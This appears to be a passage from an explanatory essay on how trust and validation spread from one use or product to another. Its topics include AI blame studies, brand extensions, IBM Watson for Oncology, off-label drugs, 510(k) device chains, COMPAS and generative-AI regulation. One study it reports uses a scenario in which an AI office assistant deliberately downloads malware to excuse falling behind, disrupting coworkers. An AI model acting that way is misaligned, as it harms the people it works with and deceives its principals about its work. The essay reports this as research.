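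Reading about an algorithm's mistakes also made people less willing to apply for benefits than reading about a person's mistakes did. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about half a point for disability benefits and a full point for family benefits. Participants were only imagining that they needed the benefits, and someone who really needed the money might apply anyway.

### Blame that spreads from one AI to all

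A good or bad act can also affect the reputation of a whole group. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this with a story about an office assistant that either followed normal procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The damage from the software disrupted its coworkers' jobs. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to act immorally, and did the same for its group.

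In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. Its bad behaviour raised the immorality people expected of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so the experiment showed no clear double standard.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated how immorally they expected AIs or humans in general to behave. The AI's bad behaviour raised expected immorality for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for all humans hardly changed (4.05 after normal behaviour and 4.15 after bad behaviour). People still expected AIs to behave better than humans after the bad behaviour, although it had damaged the reputation of AIs much more.

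Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, and that people have too little experience of AIs to have settled views of their morality. The second explanation makes the difference look reasonable. Someone who has known hundreds of people learns almost nothing about humanity from one dishonest human assistant, but she may learn a lot about AIs from a dishonest one if it is the first she has heard of behaving badly. If so, the effect should shrink as people gain experience of AI, but neither experiment tested this.

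This transfer is wider than in the benefits studies, because people generalized from one office assistant to all kinds of AI. But it concerns moral conduct, and someone who thinks AIs are less honest may still think they are just as good at arithmetic.

Richardson and Sachin designed a survey experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid unrelated ones. They propose that distrust spreads because the failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, and that people who are good at divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) may respond differently. If people do avoid the unrelated algorithms, shared software or similar tasks can't fully explain why distrust spreads.

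### Does failure spread further than success?

If people think all AI systems are alike, as Longoni and colleagues propose, one system's success should raise their expectations of the others, just as its failure should lower them. Manoli and colleagues cite research on human groups in which a good experience with one member of another group often improved people's opinion of the whole group. But neither team included an AI that did especially well, so neither can compare the effects of success and failure.

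| Study | What people saw | What they judged next | Can it compare success with failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | An algorithm fail | A different algorithm at similar work | No, it included only failures |
| Manoli and colleagues | An AI assistant do harm or follow procedure | Chatbot assistants or AIs in general | No, it had no good deed |
| Vafa and colleagues | One right or wrong answer | The same model on another question | Yes |
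| Soh and colleagues | A robot succeed twice or fail twice | The same robot at similar and different tasks | Yes |
| Biswas and colleagues | An assistant with 30%, 60% or 90% accuracy | The same assistant at another task | Partly, because accuracy always varied with the task |

The studies that can compare success with failure all concern transfer within one system. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, as in the experiments with young children, failure seemed to spread more readily than success. But failure doesn't always lower trust elsewhere. In the smart-home experiment, one room's faulty lights could raise trust in the others.

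It can be rational to respond more strongly to an AI system's failure than to its success. Suppose good systems answer 95% of questions correctly and bad ones 60%, and a user thinks a new system is equally likely to be either. She expects it to be right 77.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one correct answer should raise this to 81.5%, while one wrong answer should lower it to 63.9%. The failure changes her estimate more than three times as much as the success because failures are rarer and therefore more informative. If the questions were so hard that she expected mostly wrong answers, a success would change her estimate more.

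But successes in this example are also more than three times as common as failures. A chatbot that corrects hundreds of sentences well could build a lot of trust, even if each correction adds very little and a single blunder takes away much more. An experiment that shows people one success or one failure can't measure this gradual increase.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people an AI's judgments of 14 images, with at most one mistake. Trust depended not only on the AI's accuracy but also on when the mistake came and how serious it was. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging for a session to end well. A fair comparison of successes and failures would need them to be equally surprising and important, and to come at the same point.

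None of these studies measured whether one AI's success raises trust in a different AI at a different task. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, raises the possibility that generative AI's success at writing and art will help algorithms in general win wider acceptance. An experimenter could test this by showing one group a chatbot that writes well, a second group one that writes badly and a third group no chatbot, then asking everyone whether they would let another company's AI read their X-rays.

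## How far does a good brand carry into new products?

Companies often put an established brand name on a product in a new category, hoping that trust in the brand will carry over. Honda put its name on lawn mowers, and Bic, which made cheap plastic pens, put its name on razors. Marketing researchers call this a brand extension, and the original brand the parent brand. Almost 70% of new packaged consumer goods in the United States are brand extensions, according to *Turning Brand Extensions into Success Stories* (Peng, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2023).

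### McDonald's photo processing

In 1990 the marketing researchers David Aaker and Kevin Lane Keller published the study that most later work builds on. They asked 107 students about 20 products that six well-known brands might sell. The brands were McDonald's, Crest toothpaste, Häagen-Dazs ice cream, Heineken beer, Vidal Sassoon hair products and Vuarnet sunglasses. The imaginary products included McDonald's photo processing, Crest chewing gum and Vuarnet skis.

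The students rated the quality of each brand and how well each new product fitted the old one. Fit could mean that people would use the two products together, that one could replace the other, or that the company's skills would help it make the new one. The students also rated how good they expected the new product to be and how likely they were to try it.

A brand's quality helped a new product mainly when the students saw some fit between the two. Aaker, who describes the results in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *Brand Extensions*, adds that one kind of fit was enough. People accepted Vuarnet skis because they associated the company's sunglasses with skiing, even though making sunglasses does not teach a company to make skis. That association seems a poor reason to expect good skis, so perceived fit doesn't always reflect a company's real skill.

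Aaker and Keller also tested ways to make some of the less appealing ideas more attractive. Reminding people of McDonald's strengths, such as being fast, cheap and convenient, did not improve their ratings of its photo processing. Ratings improved substantially when people read that the service would be separate from the food and that an established camera retailer would process the film, but they remained well below those of the successful ideas.

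The students had little more than a name and a product to go on, so the name probably seemed more important than it would in a shop. When *Call back the jury* (2013) included competing products, fit and the parent brand's quality mattered less than how familiar the brand was compared with its competitors, especially when people had to choose.

### How large is the effect?

Other researchers soon repeated the study, with mixed results. In *Consumer Perceptions of Brand Extensions*, Barrett, Lye and Venkateswarlu (1999) tested the model on non-students and found general support for it when they analysed brands individually. In *Do We Really Know How Consumers Evaluate Brand Extensions?*, Bottomley and Holden (2001) combined the original data with seven replications from around the world. They concluded that quality, fit and the combination of the two all mattered, though how much each mattered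 varied by brand and culture.

Echambadi, Arroniz and colleagues (2006), in *Empirical Generalizations From Brand Extension Research*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They argued that Bottomley and Holden had estimated some of the effects incorrectly, and that quality and fit mattered only in combination. A simplified version of the model shows what is at issue:

evaluation = a + b × quality + c × fit + d × quality × fit

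In this equation, one extra point of quality raises the evaluation by b + d × fit. Suppose b is 0 and d is 0.1. An extra point of quality then adds 0.1 points when fit is 1 and 0.6 points when fit is 6. The "simple effect" of quality is b, its effect when fit is zero. That effect is 0 here, but quality still helps every product with some fit. The two teams may therefore disagree less about shoppers than their conclusions suggest, since both found that quality and fit strengthen each other's effects.

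The largest body of evidence is the meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues, which covers 2,134 effects from 124 papers and 43,849 cases, according to Bijmolt (2023) in *Meta-Analysis in Marketing*. Peng and colleagues report a 60.6% probability of a better response to an extension when the parent brand is stronger, and 61.4% when the fit is better. AMere 50% would mean no effect. Assuming the usual conversion, these probabilities equal correlations of about .33 and .35, so brand strength and fit each account for only about a tenth of the variation in people's responses.

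A strong brand still helped slightly when the fit was poor. The meta-analysis found no evidence that the effects differed by world region, which makes the cultural differences in the earlier replications look less important. It also found that similar features and images helped more than similar occasions of use.

Peng and colleagues report that only 30% of brand extensions in US packaged goods survive their first two years, about the same rate as for new brands. A favourable first impression evidently isn't enough to keep most extensions on the shelves. A good name may still help, since companies may use famous names to launch products that would otherwise have done even worse.

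### The name as a stake

Buyers who trust a new product because of its brand name could simply be showing a halo effect, but they may also have a good reason to trust the name. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, compared the name to a bond, money that someone forfeits if they break a promise. If a company puts a respected name on a bad product, buyers may decide that its old product is bad too. A company that knows its new product is bad therefore has a reason to sell it under a different name.

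In Wernerfelt's model, the quality of the old product is unrelated to that of the new one, and buyers learn about the new product from the company's decision to risk its reputation on it. This argument doesn't require the two abilities to be correlated, as the inference from grammar to wills does.

Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, study a company that chooses how well to make its products. Suppose it sells two products, and each customer buys both products twice. A customer will pay £10 for a product she believes is good and nothing for one she knows is bad. Making a product good costs the company an extra c over both purchases. If a product is bad, the customer has a chance δ of noticing before she buys it again.

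If the two products have separate names, making one badly saves the company c but risks a £10 repeat sale, which it loses if the customer notices the fault. The chance of that is δ, so good quality pays if c is less than 10δ. If the products share a name, a customer who notices one bad product stops buying both. The company's most tempting option is then to make both badly, which saves 2c but loses £20 if she notices either fault. The chance that she does is 1 − (1 − δ)², so good quality pays if c is less than 10δ(2 − δ).

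| Chance that a customer notices | Highest c at which good quality pays, separate names | Highest c at which good quality pays, shared name | What the company makes if c is £4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.00 | £1.90 | Bad products under either arrangement |
| 30% | £3.00 | £5.10 | Good products only under a shared name |
| 50% | £5.00 | £7.50 | Good products under either arrangement |

The shared name makes a difference only in the middle row. When customers easily notice bad quality, the company has enough reason to make good products even without a shared name. When they hardly ever notice, even the risk of losing both sales isn't enough to make it do so. A badly drafted will is an extreme case of the top row.

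A company's good name can also fail to guarantee a new product's quality for other reasons. A company that expects few repeat sales has little to lose. Hakenes and Peitz point out that at least some customers must be potential buyers of both products, unless customers punish the company for other people's bad experiences. The company must also be able to judge the new product before it goes on sale, or it may put its name on a bad product that it believes is good.

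*Umbrella branding with imperfect observability and moral hazard* (Cabral, 2009) shows that selling products under a shared brand name can make customers punish a failure either more or less harshly. If customers treat one bad product as bad luck because the company's other product works, the company risks less by disappointing them.

Using an old name is often cheaper than building a new one, and the marketing scholar Sridhar Moorthy argued in 2012 that this makes the name a poor signal of quality except in narrow circumstances. Wernerfelt (2012), in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality*, replied that an extension has hidden costs, including the risk to the old product and less freedom to change its price. He also said that managers often describe their plans in ways that make sense only as signalling, but accepted that researchers had more work to do to establish the theory.

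Shoppers seem to link products that share a brand name. Hakenes and Peitz describe a 1998 study by Tülin Erdem of toothpaste and toothbrush purchases, in which people's expectations of quality were highly correlated for products of the same brand. This fits Wernerfelt's theory but also a halo effect, because both predict that people who like a brand's toothpaste will expect its toothbrush to be good.

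### Does a bad extension damage the parent brand?

Wernerfelt's bond works only if a company loses customers for its old product when the new one is bad. The evidence is mixed. Milberg, Cuneo Zuñiga and colleagues (2023), in *Parent brand susceptibility to negative feedback effects from brand extensions*, combined experiments on the question and found that such damage can occur. The damage depended on the fit between the products and on whether the information about the extension was good or bad, but not on the parent brand's quality, so a reputation for quality didn't seem to protect a brand.

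Some of the damage may come from how researchers measured it. Milberg and colleagues found that the results depended on whether the same people rated the brand more than once and whether they also evaluated the extension. People who read about a bad product and then rate the brand again may guess what the researcher is looking for. A shopper who hears about the product in passing may never connect it with the toothpaste she has bought for years.

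*The reciprocal effects of extension quality and fit on parent brand attitude* describes an experiment in which neither low quality nor poor fit in a brand extension damaged the parent brand. People's attitude to the brand stayed the same or improved moderately. If this is common, companies risk less with each new product than Wernerfelt's account requires, so buyers should take less reassurance from the brand name.

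### IBM Watson

IBM reused the name of its famous Watson system for a product with a very different job. In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering system, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

To win Jeopardy!, Watson had to interpret puns and indirect clues, find likely answers in a large store of text, and judge within seconds whether its best answer was good enough to risk. It answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, but it had little confidence in that answer and had bet only $947. Its win was impressive evidence that it could answer short factual questions whose answers the show's staff already knew. Choosing a cancer treatment is different, because several options may be reasonable and doctors may wait years to learn whether they chose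 well.

IBM soon promoted Watson as a tool for medicine, and went on to use the name for many products, including customer-service software, a recipe generator, and Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. The name covered different systems, so the original machine's success on the television quiz was only indirect evidence about any of these products. The quiz may still have seemed relevant to medicine, since both involve weighing evidence from more text than anyone could read.

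Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2017 and 2018 that the system had learned largely from the specialists' own treatment preferences and from patients they had made up. This kind of training can teach a system to imitate good doctors at one hospital without teaching it whether their choices helped patients. A buyer might have assumed that Watson had learned from thousands of real patients which treatments worked.

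STAT also obtained internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one example, the system suggested treating a hypothetical lung cancer patient, who was already bleeding severely, with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. STAT did not report that the advice had harmed anyone.

Doctors in several countries tested how often the system's advice matched their own. At Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, it matched the advice of a specialist panel in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, counting both the treatments the system recommended and those it listed for consideration. A Chinese study found agreement of 96% for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer. Agreement rates are limited evidence of quality, because they can reflect differences in national guidelines and available drugs, and they don't show whether patients live longer. Still, the gap between ovarian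 and stomach cancer suggests that hospitals needed to test the system separately for each cancer and each country.

People sometimes confuse this product with another Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center. University of Texas auditors found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on that project, which never went into routine use with patients. They criticised how the hospital had handled contracts and payments, but said explicitly that they were not judging the system's science, so the audit provides little evidence about how good Watson was at oncology.

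In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The following year IBM launched a new AI platform called watsonx, so it apparently thought the name was still worth using.

It is hard to tell how much the quiz influenced hospitals. They also knew IBM as an old and respected computer company, and Memorial Sloan Kettering's reputation may have reassured them more than a television show did. The case is clearer evidence that having a reputation at stake doesn't guarantee a good product. IBM had a very valuable name to lose, and it still sold a medical product that fell well short of its promises. Perhaps IBM's managers were as impressed by the quiz as anyone else and overestimated what the technology could do in medicine. Wernerfelt's bond discourages a company from selling a product it knows is bad, but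 not one it wrongly believes is good.

### One model name for every task

A developer that sells one chatbot for every task puts its reputation at risk in some of the same ways. The people who use it for grammar may also use it for travel and wills, so Hakenes and Peitz's condition about shared customers holds better than it does for many brands. If the chatbot books a customer onto a train that doesn't exist, she can stop using it for everything. A developer with millions of subscribers has a lot to lose if many of them do this.

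AI products also offer a reason for trust that ordinary brands often lack. One model may both correct grammar and draft wills, so its abilities at the two may well be correlated, whereas Crest's toothpaste and chewing gum could come from different factories and share only a name. This reason weakens if the developer replaces the model without changing the name, or uses the same name for several models, much as IBM used "Watson" for many different products.

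The developer's decision to offer a particular service is less informative, however. Crest has to design, make and advertise a chewing gum, and managers can ask at each stage whether it is good enough to carry the name. A chatbot can draft wills unless its developer blocks this, even if nobody at the company has considered whether it does this well. Moorthy's objection seems especially serious here, because adding one more task costs the developer almost nothing.

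Users may also have less reason to question fit. McDonald's photo processing sounds strange enough to make people wonder what a hamburger company knows about film. A chatbot's answers look much alike on any subject, so users who judge fit by appearance could see a close match between tasks that require very different knowledge. This is a prediction from the brand experiments, none of which tested chatbots.

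Reputations other than the developer's may also matter. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan and found that those who trusted their government and university scientists more also tended to trust AI more. The survey can't show that one kind of trust causes the other, since some people may simply be more trusting, though the link remained after the researchers allowed for people's trust in others. If trust does spread this way, an AI could benefit from the reputation of institutions that didn't help make it and would lose little if it failed.

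A developer can also put less of its reputation at stake by telling users not to rely on the chatbot for legal advice. If the will then fails, the family may blame the woman for ignoring the warning and keep using the chatbot for other things. A promise to pay the family the £900 that a bad will costs them would give the developer a more specific stake than its brand name does, because it would lose money over that will even if its reputation for grammar survived.

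## How do approved drugs, devices and software come to be used where they were never tested?

Regulators approve a product only for stated uses, but people also use approved products in other ways. Doctors prescribe an epilepsy drug for pain, and judges consult a score that its designer built for prison and probation staff. Some of these uses help people who have no better option, and others have done serious harm.

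### Why approval covers a use and not a product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular illness, group of patients and dose. Changing any of these can change that decision. A drug that makes patients violently sick may be worth taking for cancer but not for a headache, so the FDA can't simply call it safe. Using an approved product for a purpose, population or dose outside its approval is called off-label use.

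Doctors in the US may prescribe off-label because the FDA regulates the companies that make and sell drugs and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. Companies face much stricter limits on what they may promote. In 2004 the drug company Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million for promoting its epilepsy drug gabapentin for other conditions.

A product's intended use largely determines whether the FDA regulates it and which rules apply, as Shapiro explains in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021). The FDA can infer a company's intention from its advertising and even from the product's design (Outsourced Pharma, 2021). But under a rule that took effect in September 2021, the FDA will not conclude that a company intends an off-label use solely because it knows that health professionals use the product that way (Ropes & Gray, 2021). A company can therefore sell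 a great deal of a drug for a use it has never tested, as long as nothing else shows that it intended that use.

### How common is off-label prescribing, and how safe?

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used nationally representative data to study what American doctors prescribed 160 common drugs for in 2001. They estimated that 21% of this use, or about 150 million cases, was off-label. Little or no scientific evidence supported 73% of the off-label use, or about 15% of all use of these drugs.

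Gabapentin had the highest share of off-label use of any drug, at 83%. At the time the FDA had approved it only for epilepsy. Doctors had some reason to try it for pain, since a drug that quiets overactive nerves might also relieve pain from damaged ones. In 2002 the FDA approved it for nerve pain after shingles. But Radley and colleagues did not ask doctors for their reasons, so their figures can't show how much off-label use came from such reasoning, how much from companies' promotion, and how much from a general good opinion of a drug that had worked before.

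To see whether off-label use is more dangerous, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues followed 46,021 patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions (*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, 2016). About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence, according to The Rheumatologist. The off-label share is lower than in the American study, perhaps because the Canadian study counted only new prescriptions in primary care.

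The published rates imply that 1,000 people taking a drug for a year would have about 15 adverse events with approved use and 24 with off-label use. After adjustment for other factors, off-label uses that lacked strong evidence had a 54% higher risk than approved uses, while those with strong evidence had only a 10% higher risk. That 10% could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 38%.

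Patients who receive off-label drugs may have been more vulnerable to begin with. A commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* suggests that companies may have left such patients out of trials for this reason. Their vulnerability could explain some of the extra risk. If the frailest patients are the ones left unstudied, it could perhaps also explain why the risk was concentrated where evidence was lacking. The study counted only harms, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

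For some patients an off-label drug is the best treatment available. RheumNow's *More Adverse Events with Off-Label Drug Use* (2015) notes that off-label use is especially common for children, cancer, arthritis and uncommon conditions, where there may be too little research or too little money in seeking approval. A doctor treating a child with a rare cancer may have to choose between a drug tested only in adults and no drug at all. A use supported by good trials may also remain unapproved, because a company has to apply for approval and may have no reason to do so once the patent has expired.

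This defence is much weaker when a doctor prescribes an untested drug for a condition that already has a good tested treatment.

### Small steps from one hip to the next

A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can at least see from the label that the use is new. But medical devices can move away from their tested uses through a series of changes, each too small to look like a new use.

Many devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate, instead of proving from scratch that the new device is safe and effective. Congress created the system in a 1976 law, when many devices were already on sale. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that a compromise in that law let even some high-risk devices use the 510(k)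 route and avoid a more rigorous review.

A new device's predicate may have reached the market in the same way, and so may the predicate's own predicate. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited only one predicate directly but had 33 in its whole ancestry, over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165.

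The worked example about grammar and wills helps show why long chains matter. Suppose testers gave the first device in a chain a safety score of 3, a device needs a score of 1 to be acceptable, and nobody tests the later devices. Suppose also that each device's score correlates at 0.9 with the score of the device just before it, and depends on earlier devices only through that one.

| Steps from the tested device | Correlation with the tested device | Chance that the device is acceptable |
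|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Over 99% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 96% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 69% |
| 15 | 0.21 | 35% |

Every manufacturer in this chain could truthfully say that its device was very similar to the one before it. Real chains are usually less risky, because manufacturers often submit some laboratory tests of each new device, but they can be riskier if the first device was never properly tested.

Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, are the best-known example. The FDA cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, in 2005 through the 510(k) procedure, which let manufacturers claim equivalence to earlier devices or parts of them. A new combination of familiar parts might therefore pass without a trial of the combination. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a problematic metal-on-metal hip back through 95 different devices. According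 to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), which quotes the article, surgeons had stopped using some of those devices because of poor results.

Biomet's summary for another hip system shows how little testing a manufacturer might report. The summary, in an FDA clearance document (2004), lists "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing and describes the technology as similar or identical to that of the predicate devices.

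Metal-on-metal hips needed repair surgery at least four times as often as traditional ones, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). They could also release metal ions into the blood. DePuy began recalling the ASR XL in August 2010, and by January 2013 it faced nearly 10,000 lawsuits (RAPS, 2013). In 2016 the FDA began requiring its stricter form of approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

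According to UCSF, a manufacturer can cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA ordered its removal or a court found that its maker had misrepresented it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* mentions an estimate that about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate. It also argues that "intended use" has no clear official definition, which lets manufacturers present a considerably altered device as equivalent to an old one.

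### Predicates of AI devices

Most medical AI in the US reaches the market the same way. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the origins of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from devices that contained no AI.

They also found that the task the AI performed often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. A program that flags possible tumours might trace back to one that only measured organs. Accurate organ measurements are poor evidence that a program can spot a tumour, though the two programs may look equivalent because both analyse scans.

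A later analysis, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covers 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. These devices cited 141 different main predicates, of which 64.5% used AI. AI predicates make it easier to compare similar devices, but 97% of all the predicates had also been cleared through 510(k).

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that manufacturers can support these devices with laboratory and clinical studies as well as their descent from earlier devices. But such studies often measure how well a program reads a scan, not whether patients do better. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers had tested only 3 of 1,357 devices on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

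Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is mildly reassuring, but a recall requires someone to notice a fault. Faults in AI may be harder to notice than a failed hip implant, which a surgeon can see, because doctors may put a missed tumour down to bad luck.

### A risk score reaches the courtroom

COMPAS is software that the company Northpointe developed for US corrections agencies. It uses a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. It also identifies needs, such as drug treatment or help with housing, so that staff can decide how closely to supervise someone and what support to offer.

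In Wisconsin, corrections staff began to include COMPAS scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing. The judges had a different decision to make than the scores' previous readers, but nobody had to alter the software or send it to a new regulator.

In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described one result. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the lawyers on both sides had agreed to recommend a year in a county jail. The judge saw Zilly's high COMPAS scores and gave him two years in state prison. At a later hearing Tim Brennan, who had helped to create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without the scores. Brennan told ProPublica that he had gradually softened his opposition to using COMPAS in courts.

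The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, and that the judge's use of statistics about groups had denied him an individual sentence.

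The court upheld the sentence but set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports must also warn judges that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, that it identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

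The COMPAS score might predict reoffending just as well in a courtroom as in a probation office. But a judge also has to decide what punishment someone deserves and whether prison would make them more or less likely to reoffend, and the score estimates neither. A judge and a probation officer can even respond to the same fact in opposite ways. If a man has nowhere to live, the probation officer may find him a room, while the judge may see only a greater risk of reoffending.

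The court's limits may be hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use the score when considering whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, and for many defendants the alternative is prison.

### Chatbots without an approved purpose

Someone who asks a chatbot to word her will isn't using it off-label, because no regulator has approved it for any use, whether grammar or wills. Law usually has no equivalent of the FDA to approve it, since states license lawyers but not legal software.

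Whether the FDA regulates a language model that answers medical questions depends largely on what the developer intends. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices," according to a passage that the consulting firm Innolitics quotes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). ("GenAI" is generative AI, which produces text or images.) A language model inside a product with a medical purpose can be part of a regulated device, while the same model in a general chatbot may not be.

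Innolitics, which helps companies win clearance, gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical steps, and clinicians supervise the system. The clearance is therefore no evidence about what the same model would say to a patient asking about chest pain in a general chatbot.

The 2021 rule on intended use may not settle the matter for chatbots either. It protects companies that know health professionals are using an approved product in an unapproved way. A general chatbot has no approved medical use, and many of the people who ask it about their symptoms are patients. A developer's knowledge of this use might therefore be stronger evidence of intended use than a drug company's knowledge of off-label prescribing, though this is an inference from the rule's wording, not settled law.

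### What the FDA is considering

Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) reports that the FDA revised two guidance documents in January 2026 to relax its restrictions on wearable devices and some AI decision tools. How the FDA treats decision tools depends partly on whether a health professional can evaluate the software's advice independently, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash usually can't evaluate its advice independently.

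In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA acknowledged that open-ended questions and variable answers make it harder to confine a generative AI medical device to its intended use (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). A conversation that begins with general information may end with the product telling a patient what to do. The FDA is also considering whether advice to "talk to your doctor" meaningfully changes how strongly an answer directs someone.

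The paper suggests evaluating these devices somewhat like doctors, with benchmark tests in place of board exams and then trials in realistic conditions. One proposed test would check whether a device stays within its scope during long conversations and when users try to push it beyond that scope. Manufacturers would have to test the finished device, since good results for the underlying model would not be enough.

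Passing a test modelled on a doctor's exam, like passing a law exam, would be weaker evidence of an AI's other skills than of a person's, so such a test could encourage people to trust a device too widely. Testing the device in realistic conditions for a stated use reduces this risk.

Changes to a device after clearance are another difficulty. Under existing rules, a major change to a device's intended use requires a new submission to the FDA, but a manufacturer can get some technical changes approved in advance. With generative AI, the company that supplies the model might update it when the device manufacturer hasn't planned any change. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

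The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Some of the evidence validating a use would then come from patients who were already relying on the device.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not even draft guidance. As Covington points out, it also leaves open which generative AI functions count as medical devices at all. The deadline for comments was 19 October 2026, and people had submitted hundreds of them, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

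### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI in many fields besides medicine. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider misuse they could reasonably foresee, including the ways people are likely to go beyond the instructions.

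If an organisation changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, the Act requires that organisation to take on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first would probably have to do this. It would then have to produce the evidence for the new use, even if another company had built the chatbot.

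These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as sorting emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act would do little to help the woman with the will. Its duties for deployers do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and private will-writing is not on its list of high-risk uses.

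### Validation drift

Validation drift is the gradual widening of a product's use beyond the conditions in which it was validated. It can occur even if the product works as well as it did when it was tested, because people may begin to use it for something else. The FDA also wants manufacturers to monitor declines in performance, which are a separate problem.

The new use can differ from the original in purpose, as with COMPAS, in design, as with the hips, or in place, as when hospitals abroad adopted IBM's Watson for Oncology after specialists at one New York hospital had trained it. Each extension may look reasonable to the person who makes it, because they can point to an approval, a familiar predecessor or an official report. A surgeon may assume that the FDA has seen a trial of the hip, and a judge may assume that someone has checked the score for use in court.

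These assumptions resemble a halo effect, in which approval for one use makes a product seem sound for others. But none of the studies measured what doctors, surgeons or judges believed. Promotion, cost and the lack of alternatives could explain much of the untested use without a halo effect.

Off-label prescribing is a useful but limited comparison for chatbots. Some of the safety evidence from testing a drug for one illness applies to its other uses, since many of its side effects will be the same whatever a doctor prescribes it for. The main danger of a chatbot's legal advice is that the advice is wrong, which it can be even when the grammar is good.

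Patients also get the drug through a doctor, who knows their history, can watch for side effects and may have to answer for a bad decision. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a health professional may be better placed to recognise a questionable answer, while a patient may rely on it more heavily. The woman with the will is in the patient's position, but has no one in the doctor's role.

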